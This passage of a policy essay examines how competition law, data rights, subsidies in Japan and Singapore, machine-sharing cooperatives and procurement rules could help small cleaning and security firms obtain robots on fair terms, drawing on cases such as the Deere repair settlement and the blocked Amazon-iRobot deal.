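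The extra conditions would apply to floor scrubbers, which several companies make. A cleaning firm that signed a contract stating the repair restrictions would have trouble showing that nobody knew about them. Intuitive's argument that the law shouldn't treat every company as a monopolist in its own brand has some force here, because a scrubber maker with ten competitors can't exploit new customers for long. The appeals court took no position on whether Intuitive's limits protect patients, which may be the hardest question at a second trial.

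John Deere, the tractor maker, faced a similar complaint in a more competitive market. Its machines depend on software, and only its authorised dealers had the full version of the tool for diagnosing and reprogramming them. The FTC and five states sued in January 2025. Deere argued that it couldn't monopolise repairs because its dealers carried them out. The judge disagreed because Deere decided who got the tool, according to Paul, Weiss' *FTC Settles Right-to-Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere* (2026). He also accepted that farmers might know about the restrictions without appreciating what they would cost over a tractor's life. A court could apply the same reasoning to a robot vendor that leaves repairs to franchised dealers.

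Deere settled in July 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. For ten years it must offer farmers and independent repairers the same repair tools its dealers have, on "fair and reasonable" terms. The price must take into account what dealers pay and what farmers can afford. Deere must release any new tool once more than half of its American dealer locations have it, which still lets it test new software on a small scale first.

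Farmers had also brought a class action, which Deere agreed to settle for $99 million. The farmers' expert had estimated overcharges of $190 million to $387.3 million, according to DTN's *Deere Settles Repair Lawsuit for $99M* (2026), so the fund covers about a quarter to a half of the estimated loss. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* puts the payout at about $395 per farmer after legal fees. The judge has given preliminary approval and will hold a final hearing on 19 January 2027 (Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026)). Service firms may have to bring their own cases. A landscaping contractor has sued over Deere's construction and forestry machines, and Equipment World's *Deere Settles With FTC, 5 States to End Right-to-Repair Lawsuit* reported in July that the case was still pending.

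Repair rights help a firm less if it rents its robot. Because it doesn't own the robot, it may have no right to have anyone else repair it, even if the vendor's technician takes a week to arrive.

### Buying service firms or rivals

American merger law forbids purchases that may substantially lessen competition, but the authorities can stop only the purchases they know about. In 2026 companies generally have to report a deal in advance only if it is worth more than $133.9 million. Knightscope paid about $18 million for Event Risk. Seven guard firms at that price would together cost less than the reporting threshold for a single deal.

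The authorities can investigate smaller deals but rarely do. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) found that after Congress raised the reporting threshold in 2001, investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero and mergers between competitors in that group rose sharply. A lower threshold would bring more of these mergers to the authorities' attention, but it would also require paperwork for thousands of harmless deals. It might also hurt some small firms, since an owner who plans to retire on the sale of a guard business wants as many buyers as possible.

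When a supplier buys one of its customers, the authorities ask whether the supplier could harm that customer's competitors and would profit from doing so. Suppose a robot vendor earns $4 an hour from renting a patrol robot to a guard firm and would earn $10 an hour if it guarded the site instead. Cutting off the firm is profitable only if the vendor wins more than 40 percent of the hours the firm loses. The authorities have to estimate these figures before the deal goes through, and they can disagree.

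Regulators disagreed about Amazon's August 2022 agreement to buy iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, for $1.7 billion. The concern was that Amazon would favour the Roomba over competing robots on its website. Britain's CMA cleared the deal in *Anticipated acquisition by Amazon.com, Inc of iRobot Corporation* (2023). It found that Amazon could remove competing vacuums from its site, lower their search rankings or charge their makers more, but had little to gain because the British market was small and iRobot was weak there. The CMA could examine the deal even though iRobot's British sales were only about £8.8 million, because British law lets it review a merger that increases a share of supply of 25 percent or more, and Amazon's site handled most online sales of robot vacuums.

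The European Commission looked at larger markets and reached the opposite preliminary view in November 2023. Amazon's site was an important sales channel for robot vacuums in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and the Commission thought Amazon might have both the ability and the incentive to shut out competitors. It said Amazon could, for example, withhold the "Amazon's Choice" label (WBUR, 2023). The companies abandoned the deal in January 2024. Amazon paid a $94 million termination fee, and iRobot announced it would lay off about 31 percent of its staff (Fortune, 2024). iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, and its main supplier, Picea of Shenzhen, took it over the following month.

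Critics blame the regulators for iRobot's bankruptcy. ITIF's *iRobot Bankruptcy and Planned Sale to China-Based Entity Show Risks* (2025) argues that the deal could have prevented it, and a law review commentary, *Blocked, Bankrupt, and Bought Abroad*, calls the outcome a big loss for consumers. But iRobot may already have been failing. In the month the Commission raised its objections, Refinitiv (2023) reported that analysts expected iRobot's sales that year to be almost 50 percent below their 2021 level, and that the company had taken out an expensive loan to keep operating.

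The critics are probably right that Amazon's money would have kept iRobot going for longer. But the Commission's task was to protect competition between robot vacuum makers, and iRobot was failing because of cheaper competitors, whose products shoppers can still buy. The case is more troubling for markets with few robot makers. If a regulator blocks the only willing buyer of a struggling maker and the maker then closes, cleaning firms lose a supplier.

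### Charging small customers more

A vendor could supply everyone and still harm small firms by giving large ones a discount. The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 bars a seller, even one that isn't a monopolist, from charging competing buyers different prices for the same goods if the difference may harm competition. In the leading case, decided in 1948, Morton Salt charged $1.60 a case for small orders and $1.35 to customers who bought 50,000 cases a year. Only five companies, all large chains, had ever bought enough to get the lowest price. The Supreme Court ruled that a discount open to everyone in theory could still be illegal. A seller can defend a discount by showing that it reflects lower costs or matches a competitor's offer.

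The Act covers sales of goods, though, and courts have held that it doesn't apply to leases or services. The tying provision in the same body of law does mention leases. A small cleaning firm might have a claim if a vendor sold it a scrubber for $24,000 and sold the same model to a national chain for $18,000, but almost certainly not if the vendor rented the scrubber to the small firm for $809 a month and to the chain for $600. As vendors move from sales to rentals, the American law written for small businesses will therefore protect fewer of them. The EU's rule against discrimination covers rentals and services, but only if the vendor is dominant.

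Even for goods, enforcement has been weak. The FTC had brought no case under the Act for more than 20 years when, in December 2024, it sued Southern Glazer's, a drinks distributor, for allegedly charging small shops more than chains. A month later it sued PepsiCo, but it dropped that case in May 2025.

Many economists dislike the Act because a seller can comply by ending its discounts instead of lowering its other prices. A national chain that bargains hard may also be the only customer able to push a powerful vendor's prices down, and the Act makes the vendor less willing to give it a discount. Small firms would then pay the same as their competitors, but building managers might pay more for cleaning. A vendor could also comply on price and favour large firms in other ways, much as delivery apps charged diners more to recover what they lost when their commissions were capped.

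### Keeping data and blocking other makers' equipment

A vendor can hold on to its customers by keeping the maps and logs their robots produce. The EU Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate, whether they own or rent them. A firm can get its robots' data free in a machine-readable format and have the vendor send it to another company.

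The Act also bars the vendor from using a customer's data to work out that customer's finances, assets or methods in a way that could undermine the customer's position in the market. A vendor that studied a cleaning firm's logs to underbid it for a contract would probably break this rule. Proving it would be difficult, because the vendor could say that it had estimated the cost of cleaning the building without using the logs.

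Several limits weaken the right. It covers raw data but not what a company derives from them with complex software, and a finished map of a building could count as either. A vendor can sometimes refuse to reveal trade secrets. Companies with fewer than 50 employees are mostly exempt, which helps start-ups but leaves their customers without the right. A competing robot maker that receives the data can use them to serve the customer, but not to develop a competing robot, so the right does little to reduce a large vendor's advantage in training data.

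The Act goes further on cloud switching, banning cloud companies from charging customers to switch, including for moving their data out, from 12 January 2027. The online software that manages a fleet of robots might count as a cloud service, but the robots wouldn't, and a cleaning firm that switched vendors would still have to pay for new machines and set them up.

The EU's Digital Markets Act has stronger rules but is unlikely to apply to robots soon. It bars the largest platforms, called gatekeepers, from using their business customers' private data to compete with them and from ranking their own products higher. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has annual EU sales of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and its platform has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. Humanoid makers still ship only tens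 of thousands of robots a year. The Commission can also designate smaller companies, but only for services on the Act's list, which includes operating systems and cloud computing but not robots.

Even with full access to the data, a cleaning firm needs machines that can use the data. Industry groups have written some of the necessary standards. VDA 5050, developed by German car and machinery makers, lets one control system send orders to driverless warehouse vehicles from different manufacturers. A standard from MassRobotics, an American robotics centre, lets robots from different makers share their location and status so that they can avoid each other. The engineering body IEEE published a common format for maps in 2015. Makers don't have to use any of these standards, and a vendor with a large market share has little reason to make it easy for customers to leave.

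Forcing a dominant company to make its products work with those of its rivals can take many years. In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to disclose the information that competing server software needed to work with Windows. Microsoft complied fully only in October 2007, almost nine years after the original complaint. The Commission fined it a further €899 million for the delay, and a court later reduced that fine to €860 million. Robots would add safety and security problems. If one company's software steers another company's scrubber into a visitor, each company can blame the other. A detailed map of a bank or hospital is also useful to burglars, so sharing it more widely increases the risk to the building's owner.

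### Equal treatment or separate owners?

A legislature or regulator could go beyond these rules and require a dominant vendor to supply outside firms on the same terms as its own crews. It could also forbid the vendor from running a service at all.

A duty of equal treatment is difficult to enforce because the vendor knows far more than the regulator. BT, for example, owned most of Britain's phone network and also sold phone and internet services in competition with companies that relied on the network. In 2005 it agreed to put the network into a separate division, Openreach, which had to serve BT and its competitors on the same terms. In 2017 the regulator, Ofcom, fined BT £42 million because Openreach had cut the compensation it owed competitors for late installations in 2013 and 2014. A small cleaning firm treated unfairly by its robot vendor might not survive long enough for a regulator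 to act.

Robots make some of this easier to check, since they record their own faults, repairs and software versions. Prices are harder to check, because even if a vendor has to charge its own crews the same $20 an hour as everyone else, the crews may look unprofitable on paper while the parent company collects the rent. This lets the vendor keep its cleaning prices too low for anyone else to match. To stop this, the regulator would also have to check that the crews cover their costs, as IBM's service bureau had to. Separation removes this problem, and the regulator then mainly has to watch for shared ownership and secret exclusive deals.

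Separation sacrifices more efficiency. In the earlier example, competing vendors could clean for $9 an hour and independent firms for $11, so a ban on vendors' own crews would cost building managers $2 an hour. The ban would also stop vendors from testing unfinished robots with their own staff, which Electric Sheep found useful. An equal-treatment duty allows such testing but may slow it down if the vendor can't use a new model until it has enough for everyone. The Deere settlement's rule for new tools suggests a compromise. A vendor could test a new robot with its own crews but would have to offer it to other firms once half of its own sites used it.

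Neither approach is reliably faster:

| Measure | Started | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal access to Deere's repair tools | Lawsuit, January 2025 | Settlement, July 2026 |
| Access to Microsoft's server information | Complaint, December 1998 | Full compliance, October 2007 |
| Separate owners for Pullman's two businesses | Lawsuit, July 1940 | Sale, 1947 |
| Separate owners for airlines and aircraft makers | Air Mail Act, June 1934 | Deadline, end of 1934 |

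How hard the company resists seems to matter more than the type of remedy. Deere settled, while Microsoft and Pullman fought. The aircraft makers could do little to resist because their airlines needed the mail payments.

Separation would be a mistake for most robot vendors at present. It would bar companies such as Tau from cleaning homes before they have any market power, and Tau could later compete with whichever vendor becomes dominant. Equal treatment is the better first step for a dominant vendor that already rents to its competitors. Separation makes more sense if such a vendor keeps breaking the rules. A law could set that condition in advance, so that small firms wouldn't have to wait through a second lawsuit as long as the first.

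## What would help small firms obtain robots on fair terms?

Laws that restrain a dominant vendor do little for a cleaning firm that can't pay for a robot or has nobody to look after it. Other measures are meant to strengthen such firms by giving them money, letting them share machines or helping them win customers.

### Japan's grants for labour-saving machines

Japan pays small firms up to half the price of machines that save labour. Under a scheme set up in 2024, a firm picks a product from an official catalogue that includes cleaning robots. 中小企業基盤整備機構's *中小企業省力化投資補助事業（カタログ注文型）公募要領* (2026), the official guidelines, admits most service businesses with no more than 100 regular employees or ¥50 million of capital. The maximum grant depends on the number of employees:

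| Employees | Usual maximum | With large pay rises |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | ¥5 million (roughly $30,000) | ¥7.5 million |
| 6 to 20 | ¥7.5 million | ¥10 million |
| 21 or more | ¥10 million | ¥15 million |

Applicants must explain why they need to save labour, for example because nobody answered a job advertisement, and must plan to raise productivity by 3 percent a year for three years. In its summary, *エッセンシャルサービス省力化補助金の概要* (2026), the economy ministry (経済産業省) promises a decision within one to two months on an application of about one page, while other grants require 10 to 15 pages and take about three months.

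The grant also covers leases and up to 12 months of ordinary rental. The firm applies together with a registered seller, which shares responsibility for the project and can lose its registration if many of its customers fall far short of their productivity targets. Registered makers and sellers can't claim for the kinds of product they have registered, so a vendor can't use the grant to equip its own cleaning crews.

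Hardly any cleaning or guard firms have benefited so far. *全国的なサポート体制の整備及び補助金の活用状況・省力化投資の実績について* (2026), a report by the government's small-business agency (中小企業庁), lists 9,941 awards between April 2025 and February 2026 under the catalogue scheme and a companion scheme for custom-built equipment. Building-maintenance companies, which do much of Japan's commercial cleaning, received 31 and security companies five, compared with 3,555 for manufacturers. The true numbers may be higher, because the agency lists 3,983 awards only as "other". But 80 security companies won grants for software in the same period, so guard firms do apply for public money and may not have found a robot worth buying.

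Some of the subsidy money may reduce the work available to cleaning firms. One success story in 中小企業庁's *中小企業省力化投資補助事業 効果検証シナリオ（第２版）* (2026) is a hotel whose robot took over two people's work cleaning the lobby and corridors. A hotel with its own subsidised robot has less need for a cleaning contractor.

There are no results yet on whether the grants raise productivity. The agency aims for half of recipients to achieve the 3 percent growth by fiscal 2030, and will rely on their own reports to measure it. It could compare recipients with rejected applicants, who are asked under the guidelines to cooperate with evaluations.

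The Japanese finance ministry's *令和８年度 予算執行調査の調査結果の概要* (2026) reviewed a related grant for much larger investments. It found that 27 percent of 311 recipients had left surplus cash unused, taken out no new loans, or both, so some of them would probably have invested without the grant. A cleaning firm with five employees is less likely to invest without a grant, because it rarely has much spare cash.

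Japan pays the grant only after the small firm has bought the machine. A loan or a lease can cover the cost until then. Renting often removes the need for a loan, as it already does for some small American factories. Sisson reports in *The robots are coming... to help small businesses, actually* that the robot company Formic rents out packing machines from $3,500 a month, compared with about $4,160 in wages for a warehouse worker.

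Firms seeking a subsidy for custom-built equipment must go through a more competitive application process. PR Times' *Selected Subsidy Recipients for the 5th Public Offering* (2026) reports that 1,251 of 2,035 applicants succeeded in the fifth round. The seventh-round guidelines, 中小企業基盤整備機構's *中小企業省力化投資補助事業（一般型）公募要領* (2026), warn applicants about consultants who charge excessive success fees.

### Singapore's cleaning robots

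The government agency EnterpriseSG says Singapore's Productivity Solutions Grant covers up to half the cost of approved equipment and software, to a maximum of S$30,000 (a little over US$20,000). The grant applies to toilet-cleaning robots, which a firm can buy or lease, according to GoBusiness' *Toilet Cleaning Robot*.

Singapore's grant definition of a small firm is generous. EnterpriseSG's *Productivity Solutions Grant* sets the limit at S$100 million of group turnover or 200 workers, and a company needs to meet only one of the two. *New Initiatives Launched at Catalyst 2026 to Drive Innovation* (2026), a release from NEA, the environment agency, presents RS Facilities Services, which has more than 1,400 cleaners at over 100 sites, as a small or medium-sized firm that uses toilet-cleaning robots. The company began as a subcontractor in 2013, so cleaning in Singapore has been open to newcomers.

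NEA reports that more than nine in ten companies in cleaning, waste and pest control used at least one digital tool made for their sector in 2025, up from just over three in ten in 2021. The figure includes scheduling software, so it is weak evidence of how many use robots.

Singapore has better evidence than Japan on what its grants achieve, though the evidence is not specific to robots. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Impact Evaluation of SMEs Go Digital Programme* (2023), using data from 2017 to 2020, found that the Productivity Solutions Grant raised firms' productivity by 3.0 percent and revenue by 2.2 percent. Smaller firms gained the most, and tools designed for one industry worked almost twice as well as general ones.

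A larger grant for tailor-made projects had similar effects. Economic Survey of Singapore's *Impact Evaluation of Enterprise Singapore's Enterprise Development Grant (EDG)* (2026) links it to extra revenue growth of 1.9 percent a year. In a version where a leading company helps a group of small ones, revenue rose by 0.7 percent a year, and the smallest firms benefited most. The method accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as better management, but not for a firm applying because it has just decided to expand, so these figures may overstate the grants' effects.

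Misuse of the grants seems limited. Auditors checked more than 1,100 projects over three years and found problems with about 3 percent, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on data on post-disbursement audits on PSG-funded projects* (2025). The grants for those projects averaged less than S$8,000.

Small cleaning firms in Singapore can use a government grant to buy HYTRON, a toilet-cleaning robot. Its maker is a subsidiary of Primech Holdings, which also runs a large cleaning business, according to Reuters' *Primech AI's HYTRON Cleaning Robot Wins NEA Approval for Singapore Government Grant* (2025). A small firm that buys the robot could therefore become dependent on a competitor.

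### Who keeps the subsidy?

If vendors know that the government will pay half the price of a robot, they may raise their prices. Suppose a scrubber is worth at most $30,000 to a cleaning firm, and a grant covers half the price, up to a maximum grant of $12,000. If several vendors compete and charge $24,000, the firm pays $12,000. A vendor without competitors could raise its price from $30,000 to $42,000 once the grant is introduced. The firm would still pay $30,000, and the vendor would keep the whole subsidy.

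Japan's subsidy scheme caps the subsidy for each product, bans cashback and forbids sellers from registering products at prices raised for the scheme. Inspectors can arrive unannounced, and the scheme can expel and publicly name sellers who cheat. But inspectors need an ordinary price for comparison, and there may hardly be one if most buyers have a grant.

In Singapore, a member of parliament asked how the government made sure that vendors passed on the falling cost of technology. MDDI (2025), the digital ministry, replied that choice among vendors keeps prices competitive, but gave no price data. Neither country has published a study of how its grants affected robot prices. In the United States, the economist Austan Goolsbee estimated in 1998 that a 10 percent investment tax credit raised equipment prices by 3.5 to 7 percent, while Kevin Hassett and Glenn Hubbard found little effect on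 prices.

Some grant rules also weaken competition between vendors. Japan doesn't subsidise used machines, and a firm that sells a subsidised robot early may have to repay part of the grant. Both rules hold back a second-hand market. Such a market was the most useful result of the United Shoe decree for small manufacturers. In the custom-equipment scheme, buyers of certified innovative products from small makers get preference and don't need competing quotes, according to *イノベーション製品応援プログラム* (2025). This helps new makers enter but removes a check on their prices.

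### How farmers share machines

French farmers have shared machines since the 1940s through cooperatives called CUMA (*coopératives d'utilisation de matériel agricole*). In the early 2020s there were around 10,000 CUMA, with about 200,000 members. The cooperative owns the machine, such as a combine harvester. Members who want to use it buy shares in proportion to their expected use and commit for several years. They then pay by the hour or hectare at a rate that covers the cooperative's costs. Each member has one vote, regardless of farm size.

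Germany's machinery rings, which began in Bavaria in 1958, connect farmers who own machines with neighbours who need them. A farmer with a harvester harvests a neighbour's field for an agreed rate, and the ring's office arranges the work and the billing. The rings usually own no machines themselves. Roughly 240 rings have more than 180,000 members in total.

Queues are the best-known problem. Everyone wants the harvester in the same dry week. A CUMA can limit the number of members per machine and rotate the order each year, but rain may still ruin the last field. In a ring, owners tend to harvest their own fields first.

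Sharing a machine through a cooperative spreads its cost over more land, but it hasn't stopped small farms from disappearing. The number of French farms fell by about a fifth between 2010 and 2020. It might have fallen faster without cooperatives, but there is no way to tell from the totals.

### Five cleaning firms and one robot

Suppose five cleaning firms each clean a small office where a scrubber would save five hours of work one night a week. At $20 an hour, that is worth $400 a month to each firm. A firm that rented its own scrubber for $809 a month would lose $409 a month.

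If the five firms share one scrubber and each takes a different weeknight, it makes 20 visits a month and saves $2,000 in labour. Rent is $809, moving the robot costs $600 at $30 a visit, and insurance and scheduling cost another $141. That leaves $450 a month, or $90 for each firm.

| Change | Monthly result for the group |
|---|---|
| Five members, $30 a move | Gain of $450 |
| One member leaves | Gain of $170 |
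| Two members leave | Loss of $110 |
| Five members, $60 a move | Loss of $150 |
| Five members rent a second robot to avoid queues | Loss of $359 |

The group therefore works only if the offices are close together, the firms accept different nights and hardly any of them leave. A CUMA asks its members to commit for several years to keep them from leaving. A cleaning firm may find that hard, because its own customers can leave sooner.

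Sharing a technician may be worth more than sharing a robot. In the earlier example, a firm needed 26 buildings to cover the $10,000 monthly cost of running robots. Seven firms with four buildings each could reach that number together.

Cleaning firms that share a robot also risk revealing information to competitors. They bid against each other, and a competitor could learn from the robot's map how large a building is and how long it takes to clean. Farmers mostly don't have this problem, because they usually sell at a market price and a neighbour's good harvest does them no harm. A group of cleaning firms would need to keep each member's data in a separate account. It would be easier to form between firms that rarely compete, such as an office cleaner and a supermarket cleaner. Japan's catalogue grant accepts applications from business cooperatives, so such a group could get help with the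 first purchase.

### When can small firms negotiate together?

Small firms could also ask a vendor for a discount as a group. Competition law usually allows genuine joint purchasing by firms that make up a small part of the market. In the EU, a buying group is unlikely to raise competition concerns if its members together have no more than 15 percent of each of the markets where they buy and sell.

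American courts also tend to judge joint purchasing by its overall effect. Official guidance from 1996, written for healthcare, treated a group as safe if it bought less than 35 percent of the product sold in the market and the product cost less than 20 percent of each member's revenue. The authorities withdrew the guidance in 2023, so meeting these limits no longer protects a group, but robots could still raise the concern behind the second one. The $809 scrubber costs 13 percent of the revenue from a $6,000 cleaning contract. If robots later cost $3,000, they would take half. Firms with so much of their costs in common can coordinate their own prices more easily, which is what worries the authorities.

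Since 2021, Australia has let most businesses with a turnover below A$10 million negotiate as a group with a supplier after filing a short notice. The supplier can refuse to talk, and the exemption from competition law doesn't cover boycotts.

Five firms bargaining together have little influence over a vendor without competitors, though a group that included every cleaning firm in a city would have more. In the earlier example, a sole vendor charged almost $20 an hour for a robot that cost it $6. If the group got the rent down to $13, competition between its members would lower the price of cleaning from $25 to about $18, and building managers would get most of the benefit. If the members agreed to keep charging $25, they would be a cartel. Joint bargaining is therefore more useful for matching a discount that a national chain already has than for raising every small firm's profit.

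### Drones, training and contracts from one company

SkyPSI, a Texas company launched in August 2026 with $5 million from its founder, Vic Pellicano, supplies small cleaning businesses with drones that wash the outsides of buildings. It also trains and certifies the operators and connects them with contracts. Operators keep their own companies, vehicles and crews, according to Novobrief's *SkyPSI wants to put robotics in the hands of small business owners* (2026).

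Operators' independence depends on who has the contract with the customer. Pellicano says SkyPSI brings operators into "jobs we've already won" and gives property managers "one accountable cleaning partner" (The Sociable, *SkyPSI launches to make drones work for working people, enable next-gen entrepreneurs*, 2026). If the building's contract is with SkyPSI, the operator is in effect a subcontractor, who could lose both the drone and the customers by leaving. But SkyPSI says it also teaches operators to sell their own services, and those who build up their own clients would be in a stronger position. Neither article reports SkyPSI's fees or whether operators can use another company's drones.

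Two other drone companies leave more of the selling to the operator:

| Company | Equipment and training | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| SkyPSI | Yes | Contracts SkyPSI has already won, plus help with sales |
| Aquiline Drones | Yes, as a franchise | Access to jobs in the operator's territory for the first year |
| Lucid Bots | Yes, for a monthly fee | Operator finds them |

The terms come from the companies' own sales pages, Aquiline Drones' *Drone spraying* and Lucid Bots' *Start a profitable cleaning business*. Lucid Bots charges no royalties and requires no long-term contract, so its operators can leave most easily. But finding customers may be the hardest part of starting a cleaning business, and SkyPSI offers the most help with that.

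The promised earnings should be treated with caution. Pellicano says an operator receives an average of $13,000 for a job of one or two days, so eight jobs would bring in $104,000 a year. Lucid Bots puts a typical five-storey job at $3,000 to $8,000. Its drone package starts at $2,500 a month, so an operator earning $3,000 a job would need ten jobs a year just to pay for it. These figures all come from vendors, and The Sociable discloses a commercial connection to a company in its article.

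Commercial cleaning has had a similar arrangement without robots. Coverall, an American franchise company, sold cleaning franchises to individuals but controlled many of the customer accounts. In 2010 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that its franchisees there were legally employees, because they did the same business as Coverall. American rules on franchises and business opportunities already require many sellers of such packages to disclose key terms in advance. For firms that buy robot packages, the most useful protection would be a right to keep their customers and operating records after leaving.

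### What can a firm use for free?

A robot maker in 2026 can get much of its software for free. ROS 2, a widely used set of robot programs, is free for commercial use. Its navigation package can steer a wheeled robot around a building, and Open-RMF, which is also free, can coordinate robots from different makers. The American start-up Physical Intelligence has published control models that companies may use commercially, though they still have to adapt the models to their own machines and tasks.

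Open hardware is much less ready for paid work. Hobbyists and researchers can build small robot arms from free designs, but a cleaning firm needs a scrubber that survives years of nightly use. K-Scale Labs, an American start-up that developed an open humanoid, closed in November 2025. Its published designs are still available, but customers can no longer get repairs from the company.

A cleaning firm also has to pay for safety testing, spare parts, security updates and insurance. In the EU, a firm that builds a robot for its own use takes on the maker's legal duties. Free software therefore helps cleaning firms mainly by making it cheaper for new vendors to enter the market. It could also let a local technician keep a robot running after its maker closes, but only if the maker has handed over the passwords and keys that control the machine.

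### Contracts reserved for small firms

A firm needs customers to make use of its robots, and governments buy a lot of cleaning and guarding. American federal agencies generally reserve purchases between $15,000 and $350,000 for small businesses if they expect at least two capable small firms to bid at fair prices. A cleaning company can have revenue of about $22 million and still count as small. The EU instead encourages public buyers to split large contracts into parts that small firms can handle.

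Evidence on reserving contracts for small firms is mixed. Susan Athey, Dominic Coey and Jonathan Levin studied American government timber auctions and found that reserving some auctions for small firms lowered revenue and efficiency. Giving small bidders a price advantage in open auctions would have helped them at much lower cost. But Jun Nakabayashi estimated that about 40 percent of small and medium-sized firms would leave Japan's public construction market without reserved contracts, and that the loss of competition would raise the government's costs overall. Reserving contracts seems most defensible where small firms would otherwise stop bidding.

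Small contractors that rent robots could also become fronts for large vendors. In the United States, a small firm that wins a reserved service contract generally can't pay more than half of what it receives to larger subcontractors. If robot rent reaches that level, the government will have to decide whether the vendor is renting out equipment or doing the work as a subcontractor.

### Should anyone protect small firms?

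Large firms are more productive and pay better on average in most rich countries. If a cleaning company with 40 buildings can use robots well and one with four can't, keeping the smaller one in business may mean higher prices for customers and lower wages for cleaners. The pay argument is weaker in this industry, though. Arindrajit Dube and Ethan Kaplan found that American cleaners working for contractors earned 4 to 7 percent less than similar cleaners employed directly. For guards, the gap was 8 to 24 percent. Replacing small contractors with a large one wouldn't necessarily close these gaps.

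Help that depends on size can also discourage growth. Many French labour regulations begin at 50 employees, and Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found unusually many firms just below that threshold. Some owners wouldn't grow anyway. In a review by Japan's finance ministry, a quarter of the small firms that hadn't pledged to become mid-sized said they didn't want to grow to that size.

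The best argument for small firms is that they keep the market open for others. A new robot maker needs independent cleaning firms to buy its machines, and building managers need an alternative if a vendor's own service becomes expensive. This is a reason to make it easy to start and expand a firm, but it doesn't require every existing firm to survive. In support of this distinction, John Haltiwanger, Ron Jarmin and Javier Miranda found that small American firms create more jobs mainly because many of them are young.

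Japan's catalogue grant favours existing businesses because it doesn't cover new ventures. 日本政策金融公庫's *中小企業成長加速化補助金* (2026) describes a separate Japanese grant of up to ¥500 million for firms that aim to grow to ¥10 billion in sales. Applicants already need sales of at least ¥1 billion, far more than most cleaning firms have.

Newcomers would benefit from short rental contracts, an active second-hand market and being able to take their data to another vendor. These measures would also help existing firms that want to change, without guaranteeing that they keep their customers. Grants are most useful for costs that renting doesn't cover, such as training a technician shared by several firms. Limiting how long each firm can receive help would leave more money for later newcomers.
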